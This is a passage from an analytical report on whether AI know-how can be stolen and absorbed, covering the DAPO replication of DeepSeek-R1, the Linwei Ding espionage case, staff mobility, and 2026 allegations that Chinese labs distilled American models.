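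A more ambitious attempt began badly. Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe how a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Their first plain run scored 30 per cent, or about nine problems. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent, about 14 problems, for its own training of the same base model. (R1 itself scored about 80 per cent, but it is some 20 times larger and went through more stages of training, so the team was not trying to match it.)

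Both groups used a formula that DeepSeek had published in 2024. The model writes several answers to each problem, 16 in the ByteDance team's case. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of −1, then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.5 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.5 ÷ 0.87, or about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

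One of several faults the team found in its run was that the model's answers to a problem became almost identical, so it stopped finding better ones. The cause was a common safeguard that limits how much a round of training can change the probability of any token. The usual limit is 20 per cent, which would let a token with a probability of 0.9 rise to 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit doesn't restrain that token, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training therefore reinforced tokens that were already likely much more easily than it raised the chances of unlikely ones.

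The team raised the limit on increases from 20 to 28 per cent and left the limit on decreases at 20, a fix it called Clip-Higher. This small change compounds over repeated rounds. A token that starts with a probability of 0.01 and rises by the maximum ten rounds in a row reaches about 0.06 under the old limit and 0.12 under the new one.

The formula for the advantage causes another fault. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all 16 are wrong. As the model improved, it got all 16 answers right on more and more problems. If it gets 200 problems in a batch of 512 entirely right and 50 entirely wrong, it learns from only the other 262, and the corrections become less reliable.

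The remedy, Dynamic Sampling, discards those problems and draws new ones until the batch is full of problems the model sometimes gets right. The model has to write more answers but needs fewer rounds of training, and the team found that it reached the same performance sooner.

The score rose as the team added each fix:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain version | 30% |
| Also ignoring answers that were cut off for length | 36% |
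| Also Clip-Higher | 38% |
| Also a graded penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| Also counting every token equally, in long and short answers | 42% |
| Also Dynamic Sampling | 50% |

The table can't show how much each fix helps by itself, because the team reported adding them in only one order. Dynamic Sampling might have added less than eight points if it had come first.

Some of the necessary work was more mundane. A checking program may mark a right answer wrong because the model has written it in an unexpected form, so the team had a language model rewrite the problems to make every answer a whole number. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new problem asked for the sum of its three numbers, 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. The final set had about 17,000 problems. This step is easy to understand, but a laboratory that hadn't thought of it would train its model on faulty marks.

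### What the missing details were worth

Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details, since other groups also had trouble reproducing its results, but they could not know whether DeepSeek had used the same fixes they did. Hu and colleagues, in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), reached about 48 per cent from the same base model with an older algorithm and carefully chosen settings. A laboratory that lacks a rival's recipe may therefore be able to find one of its own that works as well.

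The ByteDance team published its results on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. With DeepSeek's recipe in January, the team might have saved most of that time. That is a modest gain, but ByteDance is one of the richest technology companies in China, and its absorptive capacity in this field was very high. A weaker laboratory would have saved more time, if it could have made the recipe work.

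It might have struggled. The team reports that minor changes in data or settings can grow during training into large differences in the result, and that changes expected to help often don't. The team also found that a model's rewards on its training problems were only weakly related to its accuracy on new ones, so a run can appear to be going well when it isn't. A thief whose copy of a recipe scored 35 instead of 50 would have to work out why.

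A recipe may also suit only the model it was developed for. *JustRL* (He et al., December 2025) trained two small reasoning models with fixed settings and few refinements. The models did as well as those trained with more elaborate methods, using about half the computing. Adding a penalty for long answers, similar to one of the ByteDance team's fixes, made the results worse. Someone who had stolen such a penalty without knowing its purpose might have kept it in every later model.

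R1's recipe did not stay secret for long. Yu and colleagues released their code and data with their paper, so a competitor could start from a method that scored 50 per cent without stealing anything. In January 2026 DeepSeek expanded its paper from 22 pages to 86, adding much more detail about its data and settings. Replications since then have been easier, so they no longer show how hard it is to work out what DeepSeek originally left out. American companies publish less about their leading models, so a recipe stolen from one of them could stay valuable for longer.

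### Keeping thousands of accelerators working

The ByteDance paper credits six people with work on the algorithm and 18 on infrastructure. Such lists are only a rough guide to effort, but much of the work of training a model goes into running the machines.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures on training interruptions. In 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. That is one stoppage for every 5.8 years that a single accelerator runs, so the machines were not especially unreliable. At the same rate, a server with eight accelerators would stop about once in nine months. An engineer can therefore run a server for a year and rarely encounter a problem that occurs several times a day on a large cluster.

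The time lost to each stop depends on how quickly the team recovers. If a training run works for three hours between faults and takes ten minutes to restart, it loses about 5 per cent of its time. If engineers need two hours to find the fault and restart, it loses 40 per cent, and they would need about 60 per cent more accelerators to finish on the same day as the faster team.

Meta's staff had to intervene substantially by hand only three times in those 54 days, because software handled nearly all the other stops. Much of their operating skill was therefore already in the software. A thief could copy it but would have to adapt it to another cluster. The experience needed to write the software, and to handle the faults it can't, would stay with Meta.

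DeepSeek's reported trouble with Huawei's chips shows how closely operating skill is tied to equipment. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips, and inferior software.

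A chip that is good enough for inference can still cause problems in training. A fault during inference usually spoils a few users' answers, while other servers keep working. In a large training run, the chips have to combine their results at every step. If 9,999 of them finish a step in 10 seconds and one takes 15, the step takes 15 seconds. If one returns wrong numbers, it can damage the whole model.

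DeepSeek had some of the best training engineers in the world, but if the report is right, their experience with Nvidia's chips was not enough to make Huawei's chips work. American laboratories train mostly on Nvidia's and Google's chips, so their operating skill would lose part of its value in a Chinese data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips. A better way of choosing training problems would keep its value because it doesn't depend on the chip.

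Skilled developers could train large models on these chips. In May 2025, before the report about DeepSeek, Huawei had described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascends. In December 2025, the state-owned operator China Telecom reported that it had trained its TeleChat3 models, the largest with more than a trillion weights, entirely on Ascends. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had also trained GLM-Image, a much smaller model that generates pictures, entirely on Ascends.

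These are the developers' own accounts, and a completed run may have been slow or expensive. But they make it hard to argue that Chinese engineers can't learn to train on Chinese chips. The engineers seem to be learning by practice and with Huawei's help, as Polanyi would have expected people to acquire a skill, and stolen documents about somebody else's cluster would have helped them less.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

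A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, did take documents about somebody else's cluster. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that connect its AI chips. From May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described:

- Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the systems built around them
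- its systems for GPUs
- the software through which the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer
- a network card, SmartNIC, that speeds up communication inside Google's data centres.

The material Ding took contained hardware designs and the written part of operating skill. It described machines rather than data mixtures or training settings, and it included no model weights. The Wire China reported from the trial that Ding pasted text and screenshots into a notes program and turned the notes into PDFs. He could read the PDFs, but he couldn't compile and run them the way Sinovel did with AMSC's code.

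Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a supercomputer that had taken Google ten years to build. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate the system or parts of it. Each side had a reason to exaggerate, but their claims are partly compatible, because an engineer who knows which designs Google chose can avoid years of experiments and still be unable to build what Google built.

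Ding told investors that he could build a platform like Google's. According to the indictment, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, his company mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips in a document and wrote "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". It is much less clear whether his ventures built anything from the files.

The first venture was Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022. He and its chairman planned to buy many Nvidia accelerators and sought $5 million to $8 million from investors. The accelerators cost about $30,000 each, so $8 million would have bought fewer than 300 and left nothing for the building, power or staff. Three well-known investment firms met them in April 2023, but none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a fuller explanation of the implementation before it could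 judge whether the plan was feasible.

Ding left Rongshu that month and incorporated his own company, Zhisuan, in October 2023. He hired two full-time employees, and a third person worked part-time on finances and marketing. In November he presented the company to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched his home in California on 6 January 2024.

The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but doesn't describe the software further or report whether anyone used it. Nobody has publicly identified a supercomputer that Zhisuan built or ran. Ding sent a product video to MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme that accepted him, and prosecutors alleged that it showed him explaining technology that Google had built.

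Prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files or opened the notes after uploading them, according to The Wire China. But they argued that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details, and the Justice Department says he downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer in December 2023. This timing suggests he meant to use the files, but doesn't show that he did.

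The court rulings don't settle the matter either, because prosecutors can prove trade secret theft without proving that the thief made anything from the secret. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced him to just under a year in prison.

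In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in the theft of trade secrets "or benefitted from" it, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That wording covers a company that received stolen files but never made anything with them. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but The Wire China reports that Ding signed an investment agreement with MiraclePlus.

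Ding's case is a poor test of absorption, although sceptics can cite it. He had thousands of pages from one of the world's best laboratories and apparently built nothing with them, but his company had only about three months and a handful of staff. Hytera, an established manufacturer with three of Motorola's engineers, needed about two years to turn Motorola's files into a radio. A large Chinese cloud company with Ding's documents would have had the engineers, data centres and money that he was still looking for. The documents were also ageing, and by the time of the verdict Google had introduced several newer versions of its TPU.

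### What departing staff take with them

Ding thought he had more to offer than the files. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked him whether he knew a certain library at Google and whether it was subject to confidentiality rules. Ding replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job.

An AI researcher can easily take much of what she knows to a competitor. Yu and colleagues needed weeks of experiments to find their fixes, but a former member of the team could describe Clip-Higher to a new employer in one sentence and remember both settings. She could also mention ideas that had failed, which companies seldom publish, so her new employer would not have to repeat those experiments.

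Operating skill moves less easily because so much of it depends on colleagues and tools. After one interview, a recruiter told Ding that the company's technical department had doubts about people from Google. The department's concern was that Google had built most of its own infrastructure, which was so mature and well integrated that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere. Another company, Meituan, thought Ding lacked experience in GPU research and development. These are two employers' opinions of one mid-level engineer, but they fit Cohen and Levinthal's point about knowledge of a firm's own routines.

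An engineer's knowledge of her former employer's methods gradually becomes outdated after she leaves, but she keeps her skill in finding new ones. Lohn describes Chinese efforts to attract AI researchers through programmes such as Thousand Talents, and to coerce them through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese citizens abroad return. He adds that American policies that repelled foreign researchers made recruitment easier for China.

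Most job moves are lawful. Yonghui Wu, for example, left Google DeepMind in early 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, and the ByteDance paper lists him among its supervisors. There is no suggestion that he brought Google's secrets or that the fixes came from Google. But a senior researcher who has seen many large training runs can recognise a promising approach or an early sign of trouble. No outsider could measure how much this experience contributed to the 20 points.

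### Whether AI agents make know-how easier to steal

Lohn lists "tacit knowledge for training" among the things China may want to steal from American developers. Until recently, a hacker could hardly have stolen it, because it wasn't written down. Lohn argues that companies are now writing such knowledge down for their AI agents, using lithography engineers as his example. His argument should apply even more strongly to AI laboratories, whose staff were among the first to use agents heavily.

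Suppose the error in a training run suddenly rises. A few years ago, the engineer on duty might have looked at a chart, suspected a bad batch of data, restarted the run from an earlier copy and mentioned the problem to a colleague. An engineer working with an AI agent now types her suspicion to the agent, which tests five possible explanations, finds the right one and adds a note to its instructions for next time. A thief who copies the agent's files gets the diagnosis, the tests and the four explanations that were wrong.

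Lohn also mentions "memory palaces", verbatim records that people keep of all their interactions so that an AI system can draw on them. In a laboratory, such records could include the arguments behind a decision as well as the decision.

Lohn doesn't measure how much know-how companies have recorded in this way. The records would be incomplete. The engineer's message shows what she suspected, but it may not include what in the chart made her suspicious, and she may not know herself. Many of the notes would also be useless outside the company, such as an instruction to move work off a certain rack when its network card overheats.

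If, however, the agent learns to spot the bad data by itself, the model's weights and the agent's files contain the engineer's skill, or something that does the same job. A thief can copy that skill exactly, even if nobody can explain it. Among people, knowledge that nobody can explain is harder to steal because it passes on only through practice and long contact. A laboratory that hands its work to agents loses some of this protection, and loses more as the agents improve.

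### Whether a stolen model can replace researchers

The research skill a thief could get from stolen weights depends on how much research the model can do. Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude can do a great deal, and that the amount is rising. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of it Claude had led.

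In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers and compared the results with the original researchers' work (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

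Both sets of evidence could be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic counted work inside a laboratory where people choose the goals, check the results and can stop unpromising projects. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole paper good enough to satisfy experts. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges, who had written the original papers, may have been hard to please. Anthropic's measurements cover far more work, but the company is assessing its own product, and "leading" a task is not the same as having the idea for it. If Anthropic's figures are even roughly right, a result from July may be out of date within months.

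The more reliable finding for a thief is that the agents could do the engineering. Reproducing R1 was mostly an engineering problem. The ByteDance team knew its target score and could test every change against it, so a capable agent might have found several of the fixes. A stolen model would probably be most useful for tasks like this, where someone already knows that a method works and has to fill in the details. It could help a thief turn a stolen insight into a training recipe, which would make the model and the insight more valuable together than separately.

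Choosing a new research direction is harder to check, so a thief would still depend on people for it. A laboratory with good researchers could give the model sensible questions and reject bad answers, as the experts did in the study. An organisation without them might accept both of the failed papers. Absorptive capacity therefore still matters, but more for judging research than for carrying it out.

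A thief who stole Claude would also lack Anthropic's internal code, records and computers, which help Claude do the work that Anthropic measured. If a typical experiment occupies 1,000 accelerators for a day, a laboratory with 10,000 accelerators can run ten a day, whether 20 researchers or 20,000 agents propose them.

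## Copying a model through its outputs

A rival that can't get a developer's weights, files or staff can still try distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on answers from the developer's model (the teacher). If the public can buy access to the teacher, the rival doesn't have to break in, though American developers' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models this way.

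### How answers become a student

Suppose a laboratory wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing faulty software by learning from the outputs of another model, the teacher. It first chooses prompts for the teacher. If these cover only short programs, the student will learn little about large ones, so someone has to know where the student is weak and which prompts will get the teacher to demonstrate the missing skill.

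Then the laboratory collects the teacher's answers. In 2015 Google researchers introduced "knowledge distillation", which trains a student on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the next token a 60 per cent chance of being "index", 30 per cent "key" and 10 per cent "name", the student learns all three figures. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the word the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, that the original technique won't work on such models, and that what people now call distillation is mostly training on text written by another model.

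The laboratory can then filter the results by running each repaired program and discarding those that still fail. If the teacher succeeds 60 per cent of the time and gets four independent tries at each program, at least one try will work for 97 per cent of the programs (1 − 0.4⁴). A student that learns only from the successes may do better than the teacher did on a single try. But filtering can't supply a repair that the teacher never makes, and it is much harder for work such as legal advice, where no program can check the answer.

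The student then learns to predict the filtered answers token by token, as it would any other text. This step takes little compute if the laboratory already has a base model. *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass over that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations for a student with 32 billion weights. Eight accelerators, each running 400 trillion operations a second, would finish in less than five days. The same eight would take about 28 years to train the base model on 15 trillion tokens.

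Finally, the laboratory tests the student on new problems. The student may have become better at repairing programs but worse at explaining them, in which case the laboratory changes the mixture of examples and tries again. Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make a student worse for no obvious reason, and he calls distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

Chinese researchers have published examples of the whole process. *China copiază și la AI. Își antrenează modelele cu cele din SUA* (Moise, 2026) describes one from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

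A laboratory can also use a rival's model without imitating it. CNAS describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from training data, or to grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind R1. A short program can check a sum, but judging whether a large program has been translated correctly into another programming language takes a very capable model.

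Distillation mostly saves a laboratory the cost of finding good answers. A model in training may fail at a hard problem a hundred times before it succeeds, and its owner pays for every attempt. Once trained, it can write the solution on the first try, and the student's laboratory pays only for that solution. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A good student can therefore save its laboratory more than before.

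### What students gain and fail to gain

DeepSeek's own models show how well distillation can work. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024 when DeepSeek trained it by reward alone, and about 73 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on solutions written by R1. That was not far below the 80 per cent scored by R1, a much larger model. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American developers usually hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

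*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a small student model, Llama-3.2-3B, could learn from three commercial models. It used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's worked solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
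| Claude Sonnet 4.6's worked solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's worked solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the teachers' working, rather than on final answers alone, raised the student's score by about 50 more points on the school problems and by one to five more on the competition problems. Summaries of the working also helped, but less than the full version. The gain on GSM8K looks larger than it was, because the base model probably knew more arithmetic than it showed in scoring below 1 per cent. Meta's own instruction-trained version scores about 78 per cent. Some of what the student learned must have been how to set out a solution.

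The student's size may also limit what it can learn. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a program that called a model between 3 and 85 times per problem and combined the results. More calls nearly always improved the teacher, but they didn't reliably improve a student with 1.7 billion weights. That student still fell short even with different mixtures of data, longer training, and more of its weights adjusted. A student with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher. The larger student was presumably more capable before it trained on the teacher's outputs, so this result may have as much to do with prior ability as with capacity to learn.

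Imitation is also less reliable on long tasks, because errors accumulate. A student that takes the right step 99 per cent of the time will complete a 10-step task without a mistake in 90 per cent of cases, but a 200-step task in only 13 per cent. The teacher's successful answers rarely show how to recover from the student's mistakes, because the teacher didn't make them. Developers address this by having the student attempt the task and then correcting the attempt, which takes more computing and more skill than imitation.

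*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an idea of how much that skill matters. Its student could ask a stronger model for advice during long tasks, and the researchers later tested it without the adviser:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method, which uses the advice to correct the student's own attempts | 59.8 |
| Imitating the responses the student gave with advice | 55.4 |
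| No adviser, learning from the student's own successes | 52.1 |
| Advice and rewards, but no distillation step | 47.5 |

Compared with having no adviser, advice raised the student's score by 7.7 points with the full method and 3.3 points with imitation. Without the distillation step, the student did worse than one that had never had an adviser.

A laboratory also has to choose the right teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared students with 0.6 billion weights on tasks that included labelling text. Two teachers with 8 billion weights each scored about 68 on labelling, but their students scored 58 and 55. A third teacher's student scored 66, although it wrote worse summaries than one of the other students. How much a student learns depends on the prompts, the teacher's text and the student's own abilities, so it may learn nearly all of one skill and very little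 of another.

All these students are far smaller than the models that Chinese companies sell, so their scores can't show how much a frontier laboratory gains. But the scores explain why the gain may vary so much by skill and laboratory.

### Outputs compared with stolen weights

Weights run as taken, so the thief gets the teacher itself. The same four questions have quite different answers for outputs:

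| | Stolen weights | Collected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work as taken? | Yes, once the thief has the right software | No, beyond answering the questions the laboratory asked |
| What equipment does it need? | One or two servers for a small group of users | Accelerators for training, and a base model that took far more of them |
| What skill does it need? | Engineers who can run large models | Researchers who can choose and filter data, train a model and test it |
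| How soon does it lose its value? | When the thief's own models catch up, often within months | When the student has learned what the answers can teach, or a better teacher appears |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't be used to "steal" a model wholesale (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief with the weights could also distil from them, using every probability and all the hidden reasoning.

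A laboratory that trains a student model on another model's outputs, rather than stealing the weights, has the advantage of owning the result. It knows the student's architecture, can fit it to its own chips and can openly sell it or publish the weights. What the student has learned can also carry over into the laboratory's next model. CNAS adds that other Chinese developers can then distil from the student, so one laboratory's gain may spread to many.

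### The allegations of 2026

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and safe replies to questions that China censors |
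| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and tool use |

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions but did not publish the account records behind them. It also competes with the three companies it accused and has campaigned for controls on chip exports to China, and it argued that these findings supported those controls.

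The White House made the same accusation on 23 April. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) quotes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But Kratsios acknowledged that the resulting models lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports his narrower claim that the copies match American systems on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

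The reported number of exchanges kept rising. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Hindustan Times article reports that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months.

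On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategies. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but only weak evidence of results.

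The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period had ended. Some of the listed models may have contributed to later updates of V3 and R1, but those released after January 2025 can't have been used to train the original R1, which first persuaded many Americans that China was catching up.

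China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models". In the full statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry accuses Washington of double standards because American companies also distil Chinese models. The statement doesn't discuss any of the six companies individually or say whether they collected the outputs.

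Evidence from China leaves little doubt that the practice is widespread. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. They show Chinese universities and companies using American models to produce training data, and Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. An American official said that at a meeting in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

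### How much distillation explains

Lambert estimated that the first three campaigns totaled roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, his institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers for its Olmo 3 model.

A third of the total would be between 8 and 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's example answers. That is about one order of magnitude, though CNAS argues that even a third would exceed R1's total "by orders of magnitude". The three companies' shares were also far from equal. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. MiniMax's exchanges come to between 130 billion and 325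 billion tokens.

CNAS also reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not use distillation unless it was worthwhile. This is partly persuasive, but distillation is cheap. At $15 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Sonnet's output, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model might pay that for a small improvement.

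Some developers think the improvement from distillation is small. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the American company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a good start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. On this view, losing access to American models would not slow Chinese laboratories much. The writer says Zyphra distils too, because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write answers.

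Distilled examples can still matter a great deal at the start of reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from problems it always gets wrong. If the examples raise its success rate from zero to one in eight, training can begin. The Zyphra developer replies that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 without them, though less efficiently. A rival's model can also help later, by writing practice problems or grading attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for grading, though Lambert doubts that it could have done this during a live training run. But the argument that reinforcement learning makes distillation unimportant is strongest for mathematics and coding, where a program can grade the answers.

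The only public estimate of distillation's effect in months comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. In the Hindustan Times article, he says that China's lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The article doesn't explain how he arrived at this. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so closely, and considered several other factors, including Chinese developers' own innovation, at least as important.

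Khan and Toner may both be right. A Chinese laboratory also needs chips, data and good engineers, and losing any one of these could set it back by months or more. Distillation could therefore be worth three to six months without being the main cause of China's progress. The agencies claim more than that when they use the word "core", and they published nothing that supports the claim.

No one can tell from public evidence how large the effect is. CNAS explains that measuring it directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because Chinese developers distilled coding skill or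 because they put more of their own effort into coding, since customers pay for it.

The American companies' defences may provide a rough test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation is as important as the agencies claim, the six companies' next models should fall noticeably further behind. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the six companies can keep using answers they have already collected, and new American restrictions on chips, announced in November, could also slow them.

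### What a laboratory needs to profit from outputs

If Chinese laboratories have gained a great deal from distillation, they can't be bad at absorbing foreign technology. Just Security notes that the gain depends partly on a laboratory's ability to fit the new data into its own training. To do this successfully, a laboratory must already have a strong base model, enough accelerators to train it further, and researchers who can tell useful answers from harmful ones, which means that its absorptive capacity (γ in Cohen and Levinthal's model) is already high.

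When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It could hardly have switched so quickly without a working system for choosing prompts and processing answers. An organisation that has never trained a large model would get little from the same answers, and would do better to download an open-weight model.

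Distillation can still weaken a laboratory that relies on it too heavily, much as Lindsay and Cheung expected espionage to do. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also reports that China's industry for supplying expert-written data and training environments is relatively undeveloped. Cheap answers from American models may be one reason, just as stolen technology tended to displace East Germany's own research. The Zyphra developer expects that the industry could grow quickly if Chinese laboratories needed it, since China has plenty of experts who could write the answers.

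## What Chinese AI laboratories have shown they can absorb

Chinese AI laboratories have published enough since 2023 for outsiders to judge how well they absorb other people's work.

### From borrowed designs to leading open models

In 2023 Chinese developers mostly worked from Western designs. Alibaba's first Qwen models, released that August, and DeepSeek's first large language model, released that November, largely followed LLaMA's architecture. Because that architecture was published, neither company needed the leaked weights to copy it.

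On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This advance was harder to replicate than the last, because OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users and disclosed little about the training. DeepSeek offered a preview of a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI's and released R1 on 20 January 2025. Moonshot announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Two Chinese laboratories had each produced a reasoning model little more than four months after OpenAI showed that it was possible.

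Other laboratories soon reached a similar level. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the best Chinese model at that time, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier.

In the summer of 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. This understates R1's use, since Microsoft and Perplexity put it into products within weeks of its release, but the newer models can clearly do more.

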